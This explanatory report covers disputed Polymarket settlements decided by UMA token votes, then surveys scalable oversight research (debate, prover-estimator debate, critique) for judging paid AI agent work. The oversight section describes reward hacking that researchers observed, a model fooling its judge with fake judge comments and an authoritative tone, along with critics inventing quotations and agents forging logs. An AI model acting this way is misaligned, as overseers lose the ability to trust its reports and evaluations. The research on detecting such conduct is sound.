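Polymarket's traders buy shares that pay one dollar if an event happens, or shares that pay one dollar if it doesn't. In March 2025, UMA's token holders voted on a disputed Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote as its main example of a failed settlement. Traders had exchanged about 7 million dollars' worth of shares. Someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement, someone else challenged the proposal, and the voters accepted "yes". The countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

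The press reported that one large holder cast about 5 million tokens, roughly 25 percent of the votes, through three accounts. Many traders called this an attack on the oracle. Polymarket agreed that the result went against its guidance on the question, but refused refunds because it didn't consider the result a market failure.

Once it is clear that no deal will happen in time, "yes" shares become very cheap. At 2 cents each, 20,000 dollars would buy a million of them, and a false "yes" would make them worth 1 million dollars. The real profit would be smaller because buying that many would push up the price, but an attacker who already holds enough votes doesn't need to bribe anyone.

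A trader who posts as Tenadome argued that there had been no attack. According to Tenadome, the deciding votes came from large holders who vote in every dispute and didn't bet on Polymarket, many of them connected to UMA. They chose "yes" because they expected it to win and wanted to earn rewards and avoid a penalty. The 25 percent figure fits this explanation too. Under UMA's current 65 percent rule, a holder with that share could not decide a vote alone.

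Nobody has proved which account is right. If Tenadome is right, the outcome is in some ways more worrying, because voters gave the wrong answer without needing to be dishonest. They did what the system pays them to do, which is predict the majority. Liu and colleagues point out that when a token vote is final, there is no independent check on a wrong result. UMA relies partly on the fear that false verdicts will make its token less valuable, but that loss has no fixed link to what an attacker can gain on one question, and it doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets.

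### A suit, a bitcoin sale and a permanent peace

Later disputes involved more money and vaguer wording. In the summer of 2025, traders traded more than $200 million in shares on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in late June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The rules based the answer on a consensus of credible reporting. UMA's voters settled on "no" in July. Losing traders accused large token holders of voting for their own bets, but a careful voter with no bet could have given either answer.

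Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale to regulators until 1 June. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, someone had proposed "no" before traders noticed the filing, and some token holders defended that answer because the announcement came after the deadline. The final answer after UMA's vote on 3 June was "no".

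Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York on 3 July. They allege that Polymarket added a "clarification" that changed a market's question from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by the deadline to whether anyone had confirmed the sale by then, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the one dollar per share that a "yes" would have paid. They also want triple damages and a court order, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. Their claims include breach of contract and deceptive advertising. A few days later, Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reported on a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation. Polymarket had not publicly responded to Wood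 and Bush's allegations when The Defiant reported their case.

On the published facts, the traders have a fair argument, because a sale made on 31 May meets a 31 May deadline even if the paperwork appears later. But a rule that counts only evidence available at the deadline is also reasonable if everyone knows about it before they bet.

The largest of these disputes concerned a peace deal between the United States and Iran. When the two countries announced an interim agreement in mid-June 2026, traders had about $345 million staked on Polymarket's questions about a deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* (杨), a Chinese news report, says the rules required an agreement stating that the conflict had ended or would end permanently, and excluded a temporary ceasefire. The agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, but Pakistan's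 prime minister had described it as an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

The final answer was "yes". By then the total had reached almost 480 million dollars, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel. Losing traders object that the memorandum is temporary because it commits the two sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. They also say that it was formally signed on 17 June, two days after one of the main deadlines. One of them calculated that seven large holders controlled more than half of the votes in a dispute in which 565 voters took part.

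The losing traders also identified at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" and voted for it. UMA doesn't forbid this, though it's a clear conflict of interest. It doesn't prove that the votes were insincere, since someone who believes the answer is "yes" would also bet and vote that way. Trading continues during a dispute, so a voter can also place a new bet on the outcome of the vote.

### Manipulation, suspicion and bad wording

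The table puts the main cases together. Some sums are losses and others are amounts traded or bet, so they can't be added up.

| Case | Date | Sum | What failed | Was it manipulation? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bZx | February 2020 | Nearly $1 million taken | The lender trusted prices that one trader could move | Yes | Prices from a wider set of sources |
| Mango Markets | October 2022 | More than $110 million taken | The platform lent against profits on a thinly traded token | Yes, but a judge overturned the convictions | About $67 million returned by agreement |
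| BonqDAO | February 2023 | $120 million on paper | The lender used a report before anyone could dispute it | Yes | A replacement token for AllianceBlock |
| Ukraine minerals deal | March 2025 | $7 million traded | Nobody could review a wrong vote | Alleged | No refunds |
| JELLY on Hyperliquid | March 2025 | Over $10 million in paper losses | The exchange's fund took on a large bet on a thinly traded token | Strongly suspected | Validators overruled the price |
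| Zelensky's suit | July 2025 | Over $200 million traded | The rules didn't define a suit | Alleged, but the wording was ambiguous | The answer stood |
| Five-minute bitcoin bets | 2026 | No total known | One price at a known second decided the bet | The trading pattern suggests it | An average price would help |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale | June 2026 | Damages to be set at trial | The parties disagreed on when evidence had to appear | Wrong verdict alleged | Lawsuit |
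| Iran peace deal | June 2026 | Almost $480 million bet | The parties disagreed on what counted as permanent | Alleged, but the wording was ambiguous | Losing traders plan to sue |

The proven cases all involve price manipulation. In these cases, investigators can follow the trades on the blockchain and compare the false price with the one before or after it. Proving that a vote was corrupt is much harder because it requires knowing why people voted as they did. The record therefore probably overstates how common price manipulation is relative to captured votes.

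No one reported a *P* + epsilon bribe, or any other payment to voters, in any of the disputed votes. In each case, the suspicion was that people who already held many votes had used them for their own benefit, which is simpler than bribing strangers.

### A few wallets hold most of the votes

Two other counts support the finding above that 13 wallets could decide any UMA vote. A 2025 study found that five wallets had 45.6 percent of the votes. A Bloomberg analysis cited in the Chinese report found that nine wallets held more than half of the voting tokens.

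These figures are for wallets, and one person can control several. The large holder in the minerals vote reportedly used three. The real concentration could therefore be higher than these figures, or lower if a wallet votes on behalf of many people.

Concentrated ownership of UMA tokens doesn't by itself mean that the oracle's verdicts are wrong. Large holders lose the most if nobody trusts the oracle, so they may take more care than someone with ten dollars at stake. But this holds only while they would gain less from a false verdict than they would lose from the fall in the token's price. That becomes less safe to assume as the sums bet on single questions approach half a billion dollars.

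### Few answers lead to a dispute

Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers to Polymarket's questions, or about 1 percent. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in the newer *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposed answers up to 1 September 2026, or about 0.2 percent.

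Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data were to answers proposed before the question was due to be settled. So most of these disputes weren't about hard questions either, and an answer challenged for being early may well turn out to be right.

These figures are encouraging for the cost of running an optimistic mechanism, since at least 99 percent of answers don't need a vote. But the dispute rate counts a dispute over 480 million dollars the same as one over 500 dollars, so a low rate doesn't mean that only a small share of the money is in dispute.

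It also doesn't mean that the undisputed answers are right. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 4,334 disputes were about wrong answers. The number of wrong answers that nobody disputed depends on how good people were at noticing them:

| Share of wrong answers that someone disputes | Wrong answers that nobody disputed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 480 |
| 50% | about 4,300 |
| 10% | about 39,000 |

All three rows fit the same dispute rate of 0.2 percent. To find out which is closest to the truth, someone would have to check a random sample of undisputed answers against independent evidence. Without that check, a low dispute rate could mean either that the proposers are honest or that nobody is looking for false answers.

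Someone who notices a wrong answer may still have good reason not to dispute it. A dispute on Polymarket typically requires a 750-dollar bond, so disputing an answer that costs you 20 dollars isn't worthwhile unless you are confident of winning. The minerals vote probably made people less confident, because whoever challenged that early "yes" was right on the published evidence and still didn't get the right verdict.

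Most of Polymarket's questions are also unusually easy to check. Many concern sports results or prices, and each has traders on the losing side who want to find a mistake. It would be wrong to expect the same rate where there are no such traders, as in most paid agent work.

### What changed after the attacks

After the minerals vote, UMA and Polymarket restricted who can propose an answer. In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a new version of the oracle, which began with a list of 37 approved proposers, chosen largely for their experience and accuracy. Anyone can still dispute an answer. Restricting proposers was a sensible response to the most common problem, answers proposed too early, because experienced proposers should be less likely to make that mistake.

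The dispute rate fell. If Jia and colleagues' larger count includes everything in Nechepurenko's, the answers outside Nechepurenko's count had a dispute rate of about 0.14 percent. The list may partly explain the drop, but Polymarket also grew enormously, and many of the new questions may have been easier. Nechepurenko warns that the current list doesn't show who could propose answers to earlier questions, because the oracle can apply different restrictions to different requests. A before-and-after comparison would require knowing which rule applied to each question.

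The list of approved proposers doesn't address problems with the vote. Both big disputes in June 2026 happened after the change, and in each the complaint was about the voters or the rules. A closed list also gives more power to whoever maintains it. If the approved proposers all made the same mistake, only a challenger could correct it.

Polymarket also publishes clarifications when the wording of a question is unclear. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them timestamped on the blockchain. They can prevent disputes, but they can also look like a change of rules, as in the Strategy lawsuit. When Nechepurenko matched clarifications to requests for an answer, 83 percent of the matches fell between the creation of the request and the first proposed answer. The request often exists long before the event, which makes this timing less suspicious, but people may still have placed bets before they could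 read the final rules.

Liu and colleagues propose a more thorough reform. Before each vote, the system would estimate how much someone could gain from a false answer, and the vote would go ahead only if voters had staked enough money to make cheating unprofitable. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to reconsider it. Voters who had backed a false answer would lose their stakes, which would compensate the people they had harmed.

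In simulations with past Polymarket disputes, 99 percent of the questions that met the requirement needed at most about 120 dollars in voter rewards, assuming a mid-range cost of checking. With the highest assumed cost, the figure stayed below 500 dollars. For a disputed 1,000-dollar job, 120 dollars would be affordable but 500 would be too much. The design also depends on the reviewer being right and on being able to show that a vote was "objectively" wrong. That would have been possible for the minerals deal, but it's hard to see how anyone could show it in a dispute over the meaning of "suit".

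*Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Polymarket was testing a rebuilt version of its platform with "modular oracles". This could make it easier to use different oracles for different kinds of question, but it wouldn't solve the problems with the vote unless Polymarket also replaced it with something better.

### What carries over to paid agent work

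Any escrow contract that reads an oracle could have the same flaw as BonqDAO's. Attacks like the price manipulations are possible when payment depends on a measurement the provider can influence. If a client pays an agent for the number of visitors to a website at noon on Friday, the agent can buy fake traffic for an hour, and a counter that works correctly will include the fake visits. In the example job, the client might test whether the cleaned database matches the totals in its accounting system. If the provider can also edit the accounting system, a match doesn't show that the database is correct. The client should use figures the provider can't change, and measure results over a period or at times the provider can't predict.

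A dispute much like the Strategy one could also arise over an agent's work. Suppose the order asks for a report on sales up to 31 May, and an invoice for a sale on 30 May arrives on 1 June. The provider leaves the sale out and the client calls this an error. The acceptance condition should have specified the latest date for evidence as well as the period the report covers. It should also set out who can clarify the order and until when, because a client that can reinterpret the order after delivery has almost as much power as one that evaluates the work.

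This may be a bigger problem for agents than for Polymarket, which can reuse the same wording for thousands of football matches. A client that orders a sales report usually writes the order from scratch, so nobody has tested its wording in earlier disputes.

In other ways, agent work is safer from manipulation. Few strangers would bet on a private report, and no one would take control of UMA's vote just to gain 1,000 dollars. An attacker might do it, though, if they had hundreds of open jobs that depended on the same voters.

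The greatest difference between a large prediction market and a job done by an AI agent is that few people are watching the job. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2024 Polymarket question on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Traders exchanged about $44 million worth of shares in a few days, and people circulated elaborate fakes, including an email supposedly leaked from an HBO executive and a false version of the film's end credits. The fakes barely moved the price, while most of the genuine evidence moved it noticeably. Anyone who could tell the fakes from the genuine evidence stood to make thousands of dollars.

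A forged work log gets no such public scrutiny. The client may be the only other party that has seen the database, and it may have hired an agent because it couldn't do the analysis itself. If the evaluator accepts the forged log, probably nobody will dispute it. The public could tell that the minerals verdict was wrong because anyone could read that no deal had been signed. A wrong verdict on a private sales report would look the same as a right one. If it went undisputed, it would also lower the dispute rate, which would make the system seem more reliable.

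## How do scalable oversight methods help a judge who cannot check the work alone?

A private sales report has few readers, and even an evaluator that nobody could bribe might approve a bad one because the flaw is too hard to find. AI safety researchers have studied this problem for years because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that are better than them at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls it scalable oversight. In an early experiment reported there, people who worked on difficult tasks with help from an unreliable AI chat assistant did much better than the assistant did alone or than they did without it.

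A judge can therefore learn something from a helper it doesn't trust. This is harder when the helper gains by misleading the judge, as a provider with 1,000 dollars at stake does. Researchers designed most of the methods below to train AI models, using the judge's verdict as the reward, but an evaluator could also use them to decide whether to pay.

### A debate about a price rise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who picks the winner. Because only one can win, each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

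Suppose the provider concludes in its report that a price rise in March caused a 12 percent fall in sales. A debate could go like this:

1. One model defends the report and another attacks it. Both have read the whole database, and both state their position before they start.
2. The critic picks the point it considers weakest. It objects that nearly all of the fall was in the north, where the price didn't change until May.
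3. The defender answers that northern customers order from the national website, which raised its prices in March.
4. The critic replies that the website still charged northern customers the old price, and points to four of their invoices.
5. The judge reads the four invoices and rules for whichever model is right about them.

The judge never has to read the database or redo the analysis. The debate follows only one path through the possible arguments and counterarguments about the report. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is enough if both models debate well, because each will have chosen its strongest line of argument. If the defender had a better answer than the website, it would have used it. A model that drops its argument halfway, for example to blame the weather instead, loses the debate.

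This depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call that their central claim and treat it as something to test in each setting.

In some versions of debate, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. That rule is too harsh for a payment dispute, where a misspelled town name in an appendix shouldn't cost the provider $1,000. The acceptance condition would have to specify which mistakes count against the provider.

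The database may also lack the information needed to explain the fall. If so, the judge should reward a model that says this and can defend it. The critic might win by showing that a rival's product launch fits the figures equally well. But if the judge accepts such arguments too easily, no report about causes will pass.

Irving and colleagues tested a toy version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer during the debate. In a dispute over paid work, both sides should likewise commit to a specific claim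 before they argue.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, to work out how far debate could extend what a limited judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that can check simple claims quickly. In the table, *q* is the question, and *x* and *y* are statements by the debaters.

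| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) is true | Questions that are easy to answer |
| One adviser | *H*(*q*, *x*) is true for some *x* | Questions with answers that are easy to check |
| One statement and one reply | For some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true whatever *y* is | Some harder questions |
| A debate with many rounds | The same pattern continues, with the sides alternating | Every problem in the class PSPACE |

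PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impractically long. One example is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. One debater states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, and its opponent picks the half whose count it believes is wrong. They keep splitting until one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime. This resembles the method for narrowing a disputed computation to one step, except that the two sides don't need to have run the same program.

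The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible argument, and that the judge never gets a simple claim wrong. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to match it.

A claim about causes may also be hard to split into parts that can be checked separately. An analyst might blame the price rise on the basis of ten weak clues that are convincing only together, and the critic could make any one of them look unconvincing. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, so that a critic can attack only the overconfident ones. They aren't sure that this works in general, and note that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

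### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems but couldn't fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find.

Suppose the defender backs its claim about the price rise with a statistical model, and breaks the argument into 50 smaller claims about seasonal patterns, missing records and comparisons between regions. The critic has analysed the data in another way and is sure the conclusion is wrong, so at least one of the 50 claims must be false, but it can't tell which. If only one is false and the critic has to attack one at random, it has a 1 in 50 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise it attacks a sound claim, and the judge rules for the defender.

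The judge can't screen out flawed arguments by distrusting long ones, because an honest analyst's argument may be just as long. The defender also doesn't need to know where the error in its argument is, since an agent that has learned to produce convincing analyses could produce a flawed one by accident.

### Write everything down, or put a number on each claim

Theorists have since found two ways to limit the problem, and both ask more of the side defending the work.

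Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the defender to write out its reasoning so fully that a person with enough time could check every step. The critic then points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They prove that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing power, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, and the proof extends to judges whose answers vary at random.

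Their example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A judge would need to read only a few sentences. A provider could probably make a sales report checkable in this way by listing every query, every adjustment and the reason for each. This may be impossible for larger jobs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be far too long for an AI to write out in a form people can check, even if the AI's own version is short.

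*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the defender keep its argument short but changes the critic's job. The defender, or prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, or estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The defender then picks a claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

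If the argument about the price rise contains an error that neither side can find, the critic no longer loses just for failing to find it. The critic can now give low probabilities to all 50 claims. To win, the defender would have to show that a particular probability is too low, which it can't do reliably without knowing which claims are sound.

The proof shows that an honest critic wins on average against a dishonest defender, using about as much computing power as its opponent. It also shows that an honest defender can always win, but only if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

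When an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, a small disagreement about each claim can become a large disagreement about the conclusion. If each claim is 99 percent likely, the conclusion is 90 percent likely, but if each is 95 percent likely, the conclusion is only 60 percent likely. Small disagreements matter much less when there are three independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough. Whether each line is 80 or 76 percent likely to be sound, the conclusion is about 99 percent likely.

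A correct but delicate argument will therefore lose, so the method prevents false acceptance but causes some false rejection. That may be a fair tradeoff when people have to judge imprecise claims, but it's hard on a provider whose careful analysis depends on ten steps. The result is also recent. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

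Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game and had almost no success. They used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about long texts. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover often split a claim into pieces that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and results from such small models couldn't refute it. But a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to be honest.

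### Critics, small questions and clearer answers

A judge can get some of the same help without a full debate. The simplest method is critique. A model lists flaws in the work, and the judge decides whether they are real. If the judge can't tell, another model can criticise the critique, and so on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the evidence. Critiques by AI models have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent flaws. Larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but they are also better critics.

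Another approach is to break the task down. In one version, amplification, which Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a person splits a big question into small ones, has a model answer them, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and model working together, and use it to answer the parts of even bigger questions. An evaluator could check the sales report by splitting it into three questions that each take one simple query: when the price rose in each region, when sales fell there, and whether products with unchanged prices also sold less.

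It is hard to think of the question that exposes a flaw. Debate rewards a critic for finding that question, which Irving and colleagues see as an advantage over ordinary amplification. They add that the difference would disappear if developers trained the questioner in amplification to expose flaws in the other model's answers, which they could do. Barnes and Christiano expect obfuscated arguments to limit both methods.

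*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences give feedback to more capable models.

In prover-verifier training, a developer trains a model to write solutions that a small, weak model can check. This suits problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It could also help with the database if the provider's model learned to give a short, testable reason for every record it merged. Elasky and colleagues point out that the training rewards reasoning that is easy to follow, which can still lead to a false conclusion. The training could therefore make a wrong explanation of the fall in sales clearer and more convincing.

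### How people judge debates

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. So is a client who reads the provider's report and then questions the provider about it.

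The best-known early results disagreed. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) added mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could see in full, and on these debate didn't consistently beat a judge working alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from the judge reasoning better. Finding evidence would still be useful in the example job, where the judge may never see most of the database.

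*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Participants were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. Consultancy didn't help; participants were right 51.3 percent of the time before it and 48.8 percent after.

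This is good evidence that hearing both sides corrects mistakes that hearing one side doesn't. But 57.6 percent is not much better than chance. If such a judge made both kinds of error equally often, the two error rates would add up to about 85 percent, and that sum must be below 40 percent to make cheating on the example job unprofitable. The test was deliberately difficult, since about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, which is still too low for the example job.

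Debaters can also win by sounding better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some, they kept the story's evidence and the opening speeches but rewrote one side's later arguments, adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, or rearranging facts to anchor the judge's opinion. Among 369 participants, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study was too small to show that any one trick works alone. The researchers also kept only the debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater might have less success.

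### When the judge is an AI model

A human judge would be too expensive for most agent jobs, so results with AI judges matter more here. Those results are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent with debate, though that drop could be due to chance. In most of their tests, AI judges did not improve nearly as much as people did.

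Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. A strong model wrote a solution, and a critic running on the same model could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, compared with when the judge heard only from the solution's author.

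| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often once it could read a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a general rule.

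Where the critic helped, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before. An improvement of that size would cut the earnings from worthless work in the example job by 70 to 100 dollars. A judge like Qwen3.5 9B, whose error rates added up to 66 percent in the earlier test, would still be too unreliable, but a better judge would benefit. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added no measurable benefit, so an evaluator could ask for one good critique and skip the rest of the debate.

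A judge who hears only the provider's account of the work may do worse than one who hears no account at all. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade had no greater effect than ordinary ones, so a provider's account can mislead an AI evaluator even when the provider doesn't intend to deceive.

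Debate may not be the best format for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. The method removes the rivalry that is supposed to keep debaters honest, so it is risky if one of the models works for the provider.

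Some systems also use a different method, in which the judges debate each other. *SLMJury* (2026) found that no such debate did better than the strongest judge in the group working alone.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had models of different ability play four games, including debate and one about hidden backdoors in code. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means winning about 91 percent of the time. A model's score as an overseer rises with its general ability, but levels off among models that are very bad at the game and among those that have mastered it.

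In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each check more reliable but require more checks. If three checks each independently succeed 90 percent of the time, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four oversight games for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four as the supervised system got stronger. An evaluator that saves money by using a much weaker model than the provider's should therefore expect its oversight to fail more often.

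### Training with a critic

The strongest result in favour of debate comes from using it in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, judged the solutions and provided the reward. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in the other it also saw a critique by a second copy of the model being trained, which received a higher reward when the solution failed.

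The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it. Training on the correct answers, which an overseer normally wouldn't have, reached 77.3 percent. The two-point gain is modest, but the critic's more important effect was to keep accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy declined even though the judge gave the model higher and higher rewards. The model had learned to fool the judge by using an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained such comments.

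Providers in a market face similar pressure if their models learn from which reports get paid. A critic could keep that pressure pointed towards better work, but this experiment also gives some reasons for caution:

- When the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words at most.
- The critic conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to quibble over the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations.
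- In early tests, ready-made critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic.

Kenton and colleagues add that the solver also became more accurate in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Mathematics has definite answers, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit extends to work like the sales report, where persuasive nonsense is probably harder to spot.

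### What a market may not supply

#### An honest judge

These methods rely on a judge who is trying to get the answer right. A bribed evaluator can still approve the report after a perfect debate. But debate makes a corrupt verdict easier to expose. Few people could prove that an evaluator was wrong to accept a theory about falling sales, but if the debate has narrowed the dispute to four invoices, anyone who sees them can tell that the evaluator misread the price. This raises the chance that a false approval is penalized, which is otherwise close to zero for subjective work.

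#### A critic that wants to win

In training, the developer sets the rewards. In a market, somebody has to pay the critic, and a critic that earns money only from rejected reports will attack all of them. The critic could instead post a bond. Suppose it gains 250 dollars if the judge rejects the report and loses 500 if the judge accepts it, as in the earlier example of a challenge period. Attacking is then profitable only if the chance of winning is above

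500 / (250 + 500),

or two in three. A judge that wrongly rejects 30 percent of good reports would cost the critic an average of 275 dollars for each good report it attacked. This doesn't work if the critic is so persuasive that the judge usually sides with it, which is what happened when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit.

#### No side payments

Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two could agree on a consistent lie. Making one side's gain the other's loss is meant to prevent such collusion, but a side payment removes that protection. A provider with a worthless report could pay a critic who has no bond to lose 300 dollars to raise only feeble objections. This is worse than having no debate, because the report would seem to have withstood serious criticism.

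The client or the evaluator could avoid this by running both debaters itself. Two copies of one model would be equally strong, which Irving and colleagues consider necessary because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They also suggest letting each copy see the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to detect. But two copies share blind spots, so the critic may miss the same errors as the defender and the provider. An honest provider may also object to having someone else's model defend its work.

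#### Genuine evidence

Debate also fails if a debater can fake what it shows the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss whose result nobody reveals, which leaves the two sides with nothing useful to argue about. In the example job, the client could publish a hash of every record before the work starts, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. The judge could then confirm that the four invoices are genuine without seeing any other records. This is an advantage over a jury, which would need the whole database, but the critic still needs full access to find the invoices. The hashes also wouldn't help with evidence that was never in the database, such as a rival's sale that March.

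#### Knowing how the provider's model learned

Supporters of debate don't expect it to be enough by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) lists four things a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

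A developer can gather evidence for the first three because it controls the training. A client that hires a stranger's agent can't, and may not know which model is behind it. But the client can choose a setting that tolerates errors, for example by trying a new provider on a 50-dollar job first. It can also test the critic and the judge beforehand, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. The client would give them old reports with known defects and check whether the critic finds more defects than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

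## How do the mechanisms compare, and can they be combined?

A debate can help an honest judge find the flaw in the sales report, but it gives a bribed judge no reason to reject the report. Jurors' fees and providers' bonds mostly give people a reason to act honestly and do little to help them find the flaw. The table compares the methods using the costs worked out earlier for the example job. The lower jury cost uses the fee of 5 dollars per juror in Schuh's example, and the higher one is what three jurors would need to be paid to read the evidence properly.

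| | Jury paid to agree | Challenge period | Escalating bonds | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
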